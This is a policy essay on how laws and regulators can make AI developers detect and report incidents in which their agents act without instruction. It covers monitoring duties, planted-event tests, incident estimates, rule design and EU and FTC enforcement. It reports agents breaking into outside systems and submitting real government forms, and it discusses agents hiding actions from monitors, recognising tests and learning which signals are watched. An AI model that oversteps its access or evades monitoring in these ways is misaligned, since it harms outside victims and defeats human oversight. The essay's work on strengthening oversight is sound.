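If the law requires developers to report only the incidents they know about, a developer can report fewer by monitoring less. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year. One finds and reports 80, while the other finds and reports 20. Both obeyed the law, but the second spent less on monitoring, answered fewer questions from officials and looks four times as safe.

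Some invented costs show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose finding one more incident costs a developer $1 million, including the reviewers' time, the report and the follow-up investigation. If the developer doesn't look, there is a 5% chance that outsiders expose the incident, which would cost the developer $10 million. Not looking therefore costs $0.5 million on average, half as much as looking. The two options would cost the same if the chance of exposure doubled, the cost of exposure doubled or the cost of looking halved.

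Real developers also have their own reasons to look for incidents, since a company that catches a fault early can fix it before customers leave. Fischer and Presta note that Anthropic published a comprehensive report on its own models' breakouts, although no US federal law clearly required one. But these reasons are weaker when the harm falls on people outside the company and its customers, and regulators most need to hear about those incidents.

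### Four legal remedies

The most direct remedy is a separate duty to monitor. An inspector could then act against a developer that keeps no record of its agents' network connections, even if no agent has done harm, and the developer couldn't use its ignorance as a defence. But a company can run a monitor and fail to act on its alerts, as OpenAI did on 27 June, so the duty must also cover what staff do with alerts, and the regulator needs some way to test whether the monitoring works. The duty would also cost small developers proportionally more than large ones.

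Legislators could go further and hold a developer responsible for what it *should* have known. US health privacy law does this for data breaches, where the deadline for telling patients runs from the day the organisation knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would gain nothing by leaving an alert unread. The main objection is that hindsight makes the one alert that mattered look obvious, although on the day of the break-in it may have been one of 100,000. Courts also often judge what is reasonable by what the rest of an industry does, and AI developers have few settled practices to compare. A developer that feared being judged this way might report every doubtful alert.

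A narrower version would list the facts that count as knowledge, such as a victim's complaint or an alert left unreviewed for five days. It could also treat anything one team knows as known to the whole company, which would have mattered at OpenAI.

Penalties for concealing known incidents are easy to justify, but on their own they could discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company can't conceal what it never learned. The penalties should at least cover deleting logs to avoid an inquiry. Their size also matters. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion.

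The last remedy is a *safe harbour*, which protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues for one because developers are reluctant to disclose information that may increase their legal exposure. But a broad safe harbour could leave victims without compensation, and a company might file vague reports about everything to gain immunity. It also rewards developers for reporting incidents but not for looking for them. A better version would reduce fines but leave victims' claims intact, and would apply only to developers that had met their duty to monitor.

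IAPS also suggests something like a bond for voluntary reporting schemes. Each developer would pay in advance and get its money back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. A developer that didn't could lose money without a court case. But a developer that didn't look for incidents, and so reported none, might appear to be taking part in good faith, so somebody would still have to test its monitors.

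### Testing monitors with planted events

A regulator can't read every log, and reading a random sample would reveal little about rare events. If 100 runs in 100 million contain an event, a regulator who reads 10,000 runs at random has about a 1% chance of finding even one.

The inspector can instead plant events and count how many the developer catches. For example, an auditor could instruct an agent to contact a decoy server not on its list of permitted destinations. The staff who review alerts would know that such tests happen but not when. In their federal guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to validate their monitors, and planting events is one of the simplest ways to do it.

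Suppose the auditor plants 60 events and the developer misses none. If the developer's true miss rate were 5%, it would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 5%. For any number of planted events, if the developer misses none, dividing three by that number approximates this upper limit, unless that number is very small.

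| Events planted | Events missed | Miss rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The result applies only to events like the ones planted. If the 60 events were ten each of six kinds, the developer could still be missing up to 26% of any one kind. A monitor that catches every connection to a decoy server may also be unable to detect messages that agents leave each other, and nobody may have thought to plant any. And a real agent may try to hide what it is doing, which makes it harder to catch than an imitation that doesn't.

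Developers could also game the test. A developer that knew the planted events in advance could tune its monitor to recognise them, so the auditor should write new ones for each test. A developer could get a perfect score by making its monitor flag nearly everything during the test, so the auditor should require the monitor's normal settings and count false alerts too.

The definition of a caught event is just as important. An auditor who scored only the software would have given OpenAI credit for the alert of 27 June. It would be better to count an event as caught only if a person recognised it and told whoever had the authority to act.

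### Estimating how many incidents nobody saw

Planted events measure how well a developer finds imitation incidents. A regulator can estimate how many real incidents the developer has missed by comparing two independent sources of reports and counting the incidents that appear in both. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

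Suppose that in one year a developer's monitors find 60 incidents, and users, employees and victims report 40. Of these, 24 appear on both lists. The monitors therefore found 24 of the 40 incidents that people reported, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all incidents, the total is 100:

60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 76 different incidents (60 + 40 − 24), so nobody saw 24 of the estimated 100. That this equals the overlap is a coincidence. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total between roughly 80 and 120.

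The method assumes that the two sources are independent, so that an incident on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. That assumption can fail in several ways:

- **Some incidents escape both sources.** Imagine another 100 incidents in which agents hid their actions so well that neither monitors nor people could notice. All three counts would stay the same and so would the estimate of 100, but the true total would be 200.
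- **One source prompts the other.** If employees file reports because they have seen an alert, the overlap grows. With an overlap of 36, the estimate falls to 67 incidents, of which only three are unseen.
- **One source discourages the other.** If employees don't bother to report what a monitor has already caught, the overlap shrinks. With an overlap of 12, the estimate rises to 200.

The first problem seems the most likely with AI, because agents that deceive a monitor may well deceive people too. A regulator should probably treat the estimate as a minimum unless it has evidence that people are holding back reports. The regulator can reduce the other two problems by collecting people's reports through a channel that doesn't show them the alerts.

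Someone also has to recognise when two reports describe the same incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection only through stolen credentials. If staff fail to match the reports, they will undercount the overlap and the estimate will be too high.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The policy brief that GovAI published in September 2026 deals with many of the same weaknesses. It recommends that lawmakers:

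1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they make the changes, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

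The first two would widen the duty to report, but a developer that doesn't look could comply with both and still report nothing. The next three would do more to expose what it had missed.

GovAI bases its case for independent investigations on the Hugging Face incident. The voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The outside researchers had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response. An investigator with legal powers could have examined it and asked why staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Compulsory investigations take up engineers' time and may make employees more guarded, which is a good reason to limit them to serious events.

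Investigators also need data that developers might prefer not to keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a test in which researchers used an email to pass malicious instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. They then extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. If investigators had only a log of what Copilot did, they might conclude that it had leaked the information unprompted. They would need the email to find the cause, so a list of data to preserve should cover what an agent reads as well as what it does.

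Victims need to know whose agent was responsible before they can contact the developer. If agents' traffic carried an identifier that victims could look up, Hugging Face might have reached OpenAI at once. Developers would also have less to gain from not looking for incidents, because they could expect victims to contact them anyway. An agent might remove or forge an identifier that it controlled, so the developer should add it at the network gateway. This wouldn't help if the agent found a way around the gateway. Victims would also need their own records.

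### The EU's first enforcement

The EU has made the first real attempt to check what developers tell it. EU officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their summer incidents before telling the public, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. At that point the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules.

Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia within weeks of gaining its powers on 2 August. According to Nemko, a testing and certification company, the questions cover how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after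 release. These questions are useful because a developer has to explain how it looks for problems even if it has never reported one.

Developers still have considerable freedom over what they formally report. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an official report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. As with the Hugging Face incident, it is unclear whether the AI Act required a report.

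OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their agents' break-ins. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A company with poor monitoring could honestly give the wrong number of incidents because it had missed some.

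The Commission has also asked the two companies about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. According to the Commission, its panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on 9 October about this subject and loss of control.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although several news reports in October called this an investigation. It was preparing to open them, perhaps that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg story. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

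The biggest legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this, because both companies were testing their models at the time. If the Commission wins this argument, it could fine a developer for poor precautions without showing that the incident was reportable. That would give developers a much better incentive to look for incidents than a fine for reporting late. If it loses, the EU may have to amend the Act before it can punish a developer for ignoring what happens in its own test environments.

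The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure for such a case. It covers how developers must give the Commission technical access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can submit written observations on preliminary findings before any fine.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to use its powers. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about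 evaluation results and computing power. Planted-event tests would be one way to verify claims about monitoring.

### The FTC's demands

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special law on AI incidents, so it is using its general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a 50-page civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. The FTC is seeking documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

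In the latest reported step, on 26 October, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. OpenAI responded to the subpoenas by saying, "We will engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and design changes to its models. The demands are a way to gather evidence and don't mean that either company broke the law.

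The FTC can ask for marketing materials along with incident records, and compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. This could catch a developer that advertises careful monitoring without doing it, but it works less well against one that promises nothing. The FTC could still argue that poor monitoring is unfair to consumers, but that argument fits a leak of users' data much better than a break-in at another company.

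### People who find what developers miss

Auditors can test a developer's monitoring from the inside by planting events, sampling dismissed alerts and checking whether the logs are complete. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September committed to audits, but an auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor, or at least write the test and receive the results directly. Even a good auditor sees only a small part of a company's work and could easily have visited OpenAI in June without hearing about the message board.

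Employees are often the only people who can report that a company saw a warning and ignored it, which makes them the best source of evidence of concealment. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report certain dangers and violations, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs cybersecurity tests and notices agents exchanging messages might not qualify. Legislators could extend the protection to all staff and contractors who report in good faith to a regulator. Some reports would be mistaken or motivated by a grudge, but a regulator can check them privately before acting.

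Outside researchers can notice public traces of an incident without the developer's permission, and they found that OpenAI agents had taken over the German wiki. They usually can't tell which instructions an agent received or whether the developer already knew about the incident, so they need somewhere to send what they find. The EU's AI Office has launched a tool that lets any person or company report suspected violations of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Researchers who test systems for weaknesses also need legal protection, because the developer may otherwise treat a well-meant test as an attack.

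Reports from outsiders would also give the regulator the second list it needs to estimate how many incidents a developer has missed. Outsiders rarely know what the developer's monitors have flagged, so their reports are more likely than staff reports to be independent of the monitors' alerts. The regulator has to collect these reports itself, because if they all went to the developer, which has the most to hide, the developer would control both lists.

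## Listing the signals or setting the result: prescriptive and outcome-based rules

An inspector can enforce a duty to look for incidents only if the rule makes clear what counts as failing to look. The rule can set a list of signals to monitor (a prescriptive rule), require a monitoring plan (a process rule) or set a detection target (an outcome-based rule), and each leaves a different amount for the developer to decide. This section compares the three using a duty to detect agents that enter outside systems without instruction, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

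### One duty in three forms

**A signal list.** The developer must log each of these events, with the time, the agent, the model version and the destination:

1. An agent tries to reach an address that is not on its list of permitted destinations.
2. An agent uses a password or key that its operator did not issue for the task.
3. An agent sends data, a message or a completed form to another organisation when its written task did not call for it.

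Staff must decide within five days whether someone instructed the agent to do this. If nobody did, and the agent got into an outside system or an outside organisation received something from it, the developer must report the event within 72 hours.

The developer must write and follow a monitoring plan. The plan must identify every route by which an agent could enter an outside system, state what the developer will monitor on each route, name the people who review alerts and the people who can stop an agent, and set fixed intervals for testing the monitors. The developer must keep records showing that it followed the plan, and must revise the plan after every incident and before it tests a new model.

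**A detection target.** The developer must detect, within 24 hours, at least 95% of cases where an agent enters an outside system without being instructed to, and must flag no more than one in 1,000 harmless runs. An independent auditor plants test events every quarter to measure both rates.

The plan and the target would come with the same 72-hour reporting duty. Under the signal list, a developer has to route its agents' traffic through a gateway, track the credentials it has issued and write its tasks precisely enough that staff can tell what falls outside them, but it doesn't have to think about what else might go wrong. Under the plan, the developer spends most of its effort working that out. Under the target, it can choose its own methods as long as it does well on the auditor's tests.

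### How a regulator would find a breach

Anthropic's visa applications are a good test of the three drafts because nothing about them looked like a break-in. According to Hoefer, the practice form failed to load, and the model then found the real one on a live government website.

An inspector enforcing the signal list would compare the gateway's record of outgoing traffic with the developer's log of events. If the gateway had recorded 20 submissions and the event log contained none, the developer would be in breach, and nobody would need to decide whether the applications did any harm. But this check works only because the list includes the third item. A regulator that wrote its list in the week after the Hugging Face disclosure might have included only the first two, and that list would not have covered any of the 20 applications. The visa form is public, so the agent needed no password,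 and an agent that browses the web may well have permission to visit government sites.

With a monitoring plan, the inspector first has to judge the plan. If it covered break-ins but not real forms, and the developer had followed it, the inspector would have to argue that the developer should have foreseen behavior that no one had yet seen from an agent. That argument is weak against Anthropic in May but much stronger against any other developer after Anthropic disclosed in October what had happened.

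The detection target is the hardest to enforce from a single case. Missing 20 applications doesn't prove that a developer detects fewer than 95% of entries, because nobody knows how many entries there were. The regulator has to rely on the planted tests, which are unreliable when they are small. If it plants 60 events and fails any developer that misses one, a developer that detects 99% of entries would still fail about 45% of the time. With 300 planted events and up to eight misses allowed, the same developer would pass more than 99% of the time, while one that only just reached 95% would pass about 3% of the time. A fair test therefore needs hundreds of events, and a developer needs to be well above the target to be sure of passing.

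### The three forms compared

| | Signal list | Monitoring plan | Detection target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clarity** | High, since staff can check an event against the text | Low until the developer writes the plan | High for the number, lower for what counts as an entry |
| **Cost to small firms** | Predictable, though some signals may be irrelevant to them | Needs specialists, but a simple operation can have a simple plan | High, since a valid test needs as many events at a small firm as at a large one |
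| **Comparable data** | Good until the list changes | Poor | Good if every auditor plants the same kinds of event |
| **How to game it** | Read the items narrowly, or write very broad tasks | Write an unambitious plan | Tune the monitor to the tests |
| **Ageing** | Fast | Slow, if the developer really updates the plan | Slow for the target, fast for the tests |
| **Ease of checking** | Easy | Hard, because the inspector must judge quality | Easy to read the result, expensive to produce it |

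The most obvious way to get around the signal list is to assign broad tasks. If an agent is told to "use any resource on the internet", hardly anything it does will fall outside its instructions. As with test plans, no instruction should count as permission to enter a system whose owner has not agreed.

Companies can also abuse exemptions in a list. Some US states excused companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted. Wei and Heim cite research which found that companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

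An outcome-based rule is only as effective as the test used to enforce it. Volkswagen's diesel cars, the standard example of a company gaming a rule, were subject to emissions limits that left the engineering to the manufacturer. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the laboratory test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted. An AI model might also behave differently when tested, without anyone programming it to, if it can tell a planted event from a real one.

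### What the regulation literature recommends

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage at which the government intervenes in a firm's work. A monitoring plan applies while the firm is planning, a signal list while it is acting, and a detection target once there is an output to measure. The paper argues that the government should set a result if it can measure the output cheaply, and that it can tell firms what to do if they resemble one another and their technology is stable. If neither condition holds, it should require firms to plan, because they know far more than the government about their own risks.

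Food safety is the best-known example. US inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to work out where contamination could occur, choose the "critical control points" at which they could prevent it, and set a limit for each one. A plant's plan also has to say how often it will check each point and what it will do when a limit is exceeded, which includes finding the cause. The government doesn't approve these plans in advance, but inspectors can read the plan and all its records and take their own samples. A plant that ships contaminated food is in violation even if its paperwork is in order. An AI developer could similarly treat its network gateway as a critical control point.

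A planning duty can also achieve very little. Massachusetts required factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals, but didn't require them to carry out the plans and kept the plans secret. Coglianese and Lazer model the choice a firm faces. To use invented numbers, suppose a monitoring plan costs a developer $2 million to write and $5 million to run, and running it brings the developer no benefit. The expected penalty is $8 million for having no plan and $1 million for ignoring one.

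| What the developer does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Writes no plan | $8 million |
| Writes a plan and ignores it | $2 million + $1 million = $3 million |
| Writes a plan and follows it | $2 million + $5 million = $7 million |

This developer will write a plan and ignore it unless the expected penalty exceeds $5 million. If the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing, the fine would have to be more than $10 million. The US state laws on frontier AI allow at most $1 million for a first violation. Even where planning duties change behaviour, Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubt that the effects are large or reliable enough to make such duties the mainstay of environmental protection.

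For AI, the two conditions favour different kinds of rule for different signals. Every developer's agents reach the outside world over a network, and a connection to an unlisted address will look much the same next year, so a list suits that signal. Signs that an agent is deceiving its monitors vary between models and could change with the next training run, which favours a plan. A target makes sense for any event that an auditor can imitate convincingly.

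*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to frontier AI. It recommends specific rules only where people understand the risk and know which behaviour reduces it. Legal certainty is a further reason to be specific. The paper also considers whether companies' interests match the public's, but concedes that a mismatch can count against either approach, because companies that can't be trusted to interpret a broad principle may also exploit the wording of a narrow rule. It concludes that most duties on developers should start as broad principles, under close supervision, and become more specific as good practice emerges. US nuclear regulation instead began with detailed rules and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s.

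Schuett and colleagues think that even standards bodies should specify only what monitoring for misuse should achieve, not which techniques developers must use, because the best techniques keep changing. But they believe regulators can already specify which categories of information developers must report.

That paper is from July 2024, when harm from autonomous agents was still largely speculative. Since then, several companies' agents have entered outside systems, and investigators have traced much of the chain of events in at least one case. By the paper's test, a rule on network records could now be fairly specific, but I would not extend that to rules on how to interpret an agent's reasoning. The paper also assumes that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with vague duties. That is true of OpenAI and Google, but less true of the smaller developers that the state laws also cover.

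### Banks and the cost of caution

US banks have been subject to several of these forms of rule at once for decades. They must report every cash transaction above $10,000, which takes no judgement. They must also report transactions they find suspicious, generally from $5,000, and run a programme for detecting money laundering. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other financial firms filed about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports, according to the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN. Criminals responded to the $10,000 rule by splitting their deposits into smaller amounts, and Congress then made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the reports.

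Law enforcement seems to use few of the suspicious activity reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them for a 2018 study. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. The reports are probably more useful than that figure suggests, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and the institute wants lighter duties for banks.

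The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) why banks report so much. A bank reports a transaction when the expected penalty for staying silent exceeds the cost of a report. If a report costs $100 and the expected penalty for an unreported crime is $1 million, the bank will report any transaction with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being criminal. If the penalty rises tenfold, the threshold falls to one in 100,000. At the extreme, the bank reports everything, which gives investigators no more information than reporting nothing. Takáts suggests more moderate fines or a fee for each report.

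AI developers face nearly the opposite incentive, because they report on their own products, whereas banks report on their customers. A small chance of a modest fine may therefore not persuade a developer to report even an incident it is certain about. Defensive over-reporting could still become a problem if legislators raised the fines sharply and kept the reporting triggers vague.

Banking also offers the clearest case of a company penalised for failing to monitor. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the US Justice Department, its automated system had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored for more than six years. Prosecutors could prove this because the law required a working programme as well as reports, but proving it took years.

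### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes of self-driving cars and of cars with advanced driver assistance. The order's triggers were concrete, such as a death, an injury that needed hospital treatment or an airbag going off. The first data on driver assistance, covering about ten months, contained 392 crashes, of which Tesla had reported 273. NHTSA warned against using these figures to rank manufacturers. Tesla's cars send the company data automatically, while some competitors might hear of a crash only if a customer complained. The order listed what to report but did not require companies to collect the same data, so Tesla, which could detect the most crashes, appeared to have the worst record.

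NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. It gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. Companies had to report minor crashes of self-driving cars only if property damage exceeded $1,000, and they no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if the only reason for reporting it was that a vehicle needed towing. These changes spared companies some trivial reports, but they also meant that crash counts from before and after the change were not directly comparable. Reported self-driving crashes per million miles fell between 2024 and 2025, as described earlier, and this may be partly because companies no longer had to report some minor crashes.

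An airbag sensor shows clearly whether the airbag deployed. Few AI signals are that definite, which is another reason to start a list of signals with network events.

### Aviation and drug safety

Airlines combine automatic records with people's accounts. In flight-data monitoring, software searches recorder data from ordinary flights for listed events, such as an approach that is too fast or too steep. International rules require this monitoring for large aeroplanes, but in the United States it is voluntary. The data show what the aircraft did, even if the pilots didn't notice it, but not why it happened.

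Pilots can explain the reasons through the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to limits on using the reports for enforcement and to its being run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. They also cite an estimate that US reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten sources besides the main one contribute to that figure.

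A developer's gateway resembles a flight recorder, and the developer's engineers could play the pilots' role. The comparison is weaker because aircraft of the same type share physical limits that change slowly, whereas there is no agreed measure of a normal agent run. Airline unions also help run some of the voluntary programmes and protect the people who report, but AI companies have almost no unions.

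Drug regulators use lists differently. The European Medicines Agency keeps a short list of about 60 "designated medical events", such as liver failure, that are rare, serious and often caused by drugs. Its reviewers look at reports of these events even when there are too few for a statistical test to pick up. They use a much longer list of important medical events to help sort the other reports, and the agency updates that list when new versions of the standard medical dictionary appear. An AI regulator could copy this structure, with a few signals that a person always reviews and many that matter only in quantity.

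But listing priorities doesn't ensure that anyone files reports. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of drug side effects went unreported. To report a side effect, a doctor has to notice it, suspect the drug and find time to write. A developer's software can log listed events automatically, so a list should improve reporting more in AI than it has in medicine, at least for events that pass through the developer's own systems.

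### What developers, regulators and researchers want

Developers mostly prefer broad duties. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic argued for light, flexible rules and warned that rigid government standards would soon be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it "continues to improve incident response programs" and is developing protocols specific to AI safety. An outsider could not tell from either position which events the company looks for.

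The companies have agreed on some lists among themselves. The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement between developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information in three categories: flaws that could compromise safety or security, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Within about a year, this list was becoming outdated, because it covers attacks on models by outsiders but has no category that neatly fits an attack by an AI agent on someone else.

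The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, makes a similar distinction between sharing information and reporting incidents. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* calls for timely, actionable information to reach the right people. Its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop define incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority about a "qualifying" event. Someone therefore has to decide which events qualify, so even a developer that objects to lists in principle needs one.

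So far, advice from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA has been specific about network access but not about incident indicators. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, and they set no detection rate.

Researchers disagree about how much rules should specify in advance. Schuett and colleagues would begin with principles. Sidhu and colleagues consider the lack of standardised monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) want a central authority to set minimum requirements that other agencies can adapt. They point to US healthcare, where voluntary and fragmented schemes missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. These positions can be partly reconciled, because a regulator can leave monitoring methods open while specifying which events everyone must count.

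### A mixed design

A rule that combined the three forms could have these parts:

1. **A general duty.** The developer must take effective steps to detect agents that enter outside systems without instruction.
2. **A minimum list.** Whatever else it does, the developer must monitor and log the signals on a list that the regulator publishes.
3. **Equivalent methods.** The developer may replace a listed signal with another method if the replacement catches at least as many planted events, raises no more false alerts and still produces the figures that other developers report.

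The general duty covers what the list misses. A developer that had seen its agents submit real forms couldn't defend itself by saying that forms weren't on the list. To avoid punishing developers for problems that were clear only in hindsight, the regulator should have to show that the developer had some warning, such as one of its own alerts, a published incident at another company or a notice from the regulator.

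The list is useful to a small developer because it can buy or build the listed monitors without hiring people to design a better system. A large developer with a better system can use the third part, but it should have to prove that its system is equivalent by running the listed monitor alongside it until the regulator has seen the comparison. Otherwise, developers will pass off cheaper systems as equivalent.

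The best argument against a minimum list is that companies may still treat it as all they need to do. The food rules suggest a partial answer. A meat plant that ships contaminated meat isn't excused because it did its checks, and a developer whose agents keep getting into other people's systems shouldn't be excused because it followed the list. The general duty may also go unused because breaches of it are harder to prove. A regulator with few staff would probably enforce little besides the list, but even that would be more than any current law requires.

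### Who revises the list, and on what evidence

Legislatures are too slow to maintain a list of signals. Starting in 2027, California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. The legislature must then pass those updates for them to take effect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) advises policymakers to plan for replacing a measure as well as adjusting its value. For monitoring, that might mean dropping a count of blocked connections once agents mostly work inside systems they have permission to use.

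Schuett and colleagues would give the job to whoever has the expertise, can make changes quickly, shares the public's aims and answers to a higher authority. No existing body meets all four conditions. Developers have the expertise but the wrong incentives. Standards bodies can draw on developers' knowledge, but they often need consensus, and industry may dominate them. An agency is the best choice if it can hire or borrow enough specialists. It could take advice from a panel that includes developers, outside researchers and companies whose systems AI agents have broken into.

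The agency might revise the list every six months and add urgent signals within weeks of a serious incident. Urgent additions should expire after a year unless the agency confirms them, because a list that only grows will eventually overwhelm the reviewers. Good evidence for adding a signal would include an incident whose early signs were not on the list, the same near miss at two developers, or a type of planted event that several monitors missed.

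Removing a signal is harder to justify. Suppose one signal produces 50,000 alerts a year, of which two are real. If each alert takes five minutes to review, staff spend about 4,200 hours a year, or 2,100 hours for each real event. That might be worth it to catch a break-in at a hospital, but not a stray message. A signal with no real events may be useless, or it may be deterring developers from running careless tests. The agency should remove it only if planted events show that other signals would catch the same behaviour.

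Each revision also makes the figures harder to compare over time, which Sidhu and colleagues identify as an unsolved problem for any set of incident categories. The agency could number each version of the list and have developers report under both the old and new versions for a few months. NHTSA's data would be easier to interpret if companies had reported under both versions in 2025.

Future AI models may be trained on the published list and learn which actions their developers watch, a problem that banks and airlines don't have. The agency could publish the types of event and keep the exact thresholds and test events confidential. That would make the rule slightly less transparent, but developers would still know what they had to do.

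### Where the standards stand

In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing such standards for the AI Act, but they fell well behind schedule. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was on quality management. The European Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Because the standards concern high-risk products, even when complete they are unlikely to cover how a developer should monitor agents in its own test environment.

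International standards mostly describe processes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage and monitor its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk. Both let the organisation choose which signals to monitor. ISO and IEC have also been working on a standard for logging events in AI systems, which could help developers keep compatible records even if it doesn't specify which events matter.

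US work is at an earlier stage. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. In November, NIST listed its next tasks, which include updating SP 800-61, its general guide to computer incidents, and possibly creating new resources for model developers.

A regulator could issue a short list of network signals as its own rule now and later accept a standard in its place, as long as it keeps the power to decide whether following the standard is enough.
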